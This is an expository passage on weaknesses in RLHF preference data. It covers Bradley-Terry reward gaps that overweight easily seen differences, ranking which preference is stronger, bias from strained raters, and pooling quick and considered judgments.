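Even when preferences have a consistent order, a comparison records only which response won. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose the same way. This works if every comparison has the same amount of random variation, so that people choose inconsistently only when two responses are close in value.

However, a trivial difference can be easier to see than an important one. Suppose two answers differ only in a typo, and 99% of raters choose the clean one. Another two differ only in a drug dose, and only 60% of raters choose the safe dose because the rest don't know which is right. The Bradley-Terry gap is log 99 = 4.6 points for the typo and log 1.5 = 0.41 points for the dose. If the reward model adds the two effects, a clean answer with the dangerous dose scores 4.2 points higher than a safe answer with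 a typo.

Further training rounds widen the difference. At s = 0.5, three rounds with a moving reference multiply the odds of the clean answer by 985 but the odds of the safe dose by only 1.8. New comparisons would reproduce both gaps, because raters would still spot the typo as easily and have as much trouble judging the dose.

Developers often collect only one label per pair, so the reward model has to estimate strength of preference from choices between similar responses. If the network represents two kinds of difference similarly, it will give them similar reward gaps.

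### Asking which preference is stronger

Developers could ask raters to score each response, but people use rating scales differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes the simpler task of judging which of two preferences is stronger. A rater can then say directly that avoiding a dangerous dose matters more than avoiding a typo, even if the two preferences concern different prompts.

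Let m be the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses in a pair. Their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, since otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If the stronger gap is 2 and the weaker one is 1.5, the loss is 0.47, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary loss on a gap of 2. Training therefore keeps widening the stronger gap until it is much larger than the weaker one.

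The researchers tested this with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They first derived the strength labels from AI-assigned scores in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. With randomly paired preferences, the trained model beat ordinary DPO in 62.4% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model. A version of DPO that used the scores directly did nearly as well, at 61.3%. In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1 labeled which preference was stronger, and the win rates were 62.2% and 56.9%. The method did not make the model noticeably better at predicting which response in a pair was preferred.

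Randomly flipping 10%, 30% and 50% of the strength labels progressively lowered the win rate. When the errors fell mostly on pairs of similar strength, the win rate stayed between 56% and 59%, even at the highest noise setting.

That second result is encouraging, since people are most likely to make mistakes on close calls, but it is also puzzling. If the gaps were on UltraFeedback's ten-point scale, the noise formula at its highest setting would correctly label even pairs four points apart only 56% of the time. Labels that close to random should have done about as much harm as the 50% flips. The win rate at the lowest noise setting was also only 56%, well below the 62.4% in the main experiment, so noise had little improvement to remove.

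None of the strength labels in these experiments came from people, and the experiments covered only one round. Raters who don't recognise a dangerous dose can't report how much it matters, so the method helps only with differences that people notice.

### Raters who change

A rater may judge differently when tired or upset, after learning more about a subject, or after reading thousands of a chatbot's answers. In the earlier repeat test, people made the same choice in 68% of cases after three days. That result fits a random error rate of 20% if their preferences stayed fixed, but it fits equally well if nobody made a mistake and 32% of the preferences changed. A second repeat on the same day could help separate these explanations, because preferences have less time to change.

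Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus on strain from distressing or exhausting work. If a share f of judgments comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the overall rate of choosing that kind rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a response that should win half its comparisons wins 53%, which adds 0.12 to the Bradley-Terry gap. If this happens in every round, ten rounds at s = 1 with a moving reference multiply that response's odds by 3.3.

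Shared working conditions make the shift harder to measure. Suppose a company employs 1,000 raters in teams of 200, and the judgments within each team have a correlation of 0.1. The raters then provide only about as much information as 48 independent people would. The correlation makes both the shift and any attempt to detect it less certain, though it doesn't change the average shift.

These calculations follow from the model's assumptions and use input values that the researchers chose as illustrations. The researchers predict that strained raters will favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, and they propose five ways to test this. They also propose text measures for such responses, an audit with 200 prompts, and a pilot on three versions of an open model called Tulu 3. They report no results for any of these proposals. The pilot would test only whether the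 measures work, because linking a model's style to its raters' condition would require rater records or a controlled experiment.

Their evidence that annotation can be distressing comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. It is still unclear whether people who compare chatbot responses experience similar strain, and whether it changes their choices.

### Pooling old and new judgments

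People can also choose differently when they have more time to judge. A confident answer may look better at first and worse once someone has tried its advice. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to address a similar problem by giving long-term satisfaction more weight.

Pooling comparisons works well when judgments are stable, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, where the gold model stayed fixed. If judgments change, the pooled labels measure different things. Suppose a developer has three batches of 1,000 quick comparisons in which 65% of people prefer a confident answer to a cautious one. The developer then starts asking people a day after they have used the advice, and only 40% still prefer the confident answer. After one new batch of 1,000, the confident answer still wins 59% of the pooled comparisons. The cautious answer moves ahead only after five new batches, and until then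 each round trains the policy towards confidence.

The pooled figure of 59% describes neither the quick judgments nor the considered ones. Discarding the old labels would fix that but would also lose information about everything the two kinds of judgment agree on. Another option is to record when and how people made each comparison and give this to the reward model as an input. The model can then learn from all the labels and score responses as people would judge them after a day.

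Repeating some pairs in every round, as suggested earlier, also helps to distinguish changing preferences from cyclic ones. Suppose raters at first like long answers with headings, grow tired of them once the policy writes nothing else, and later come to miss them. The policy could then alternate between styles, much as in the three-group example, even though raters had a consistent order of preference at every moment. Win rates on the repeated pairs change if preferences are changing, but stay the same if preferences are cyclic, even as the policy circles.

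Developers could also train raters to judge in the way the reward model assumes, for example by scoring each answer against fixed criteria and choosing the one with the higher total. This would make the labels more consistent, so a single score would fit them better. But users without that training might still have cyclic or changing preferences, and the reward model would no longer learn about those preferences.

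Whether considered judgments are the right target depends on the task. For medical advice, an opinion formed after checking the facts is more useful than a first impression, but for a joke, the first reaction may be what matters.
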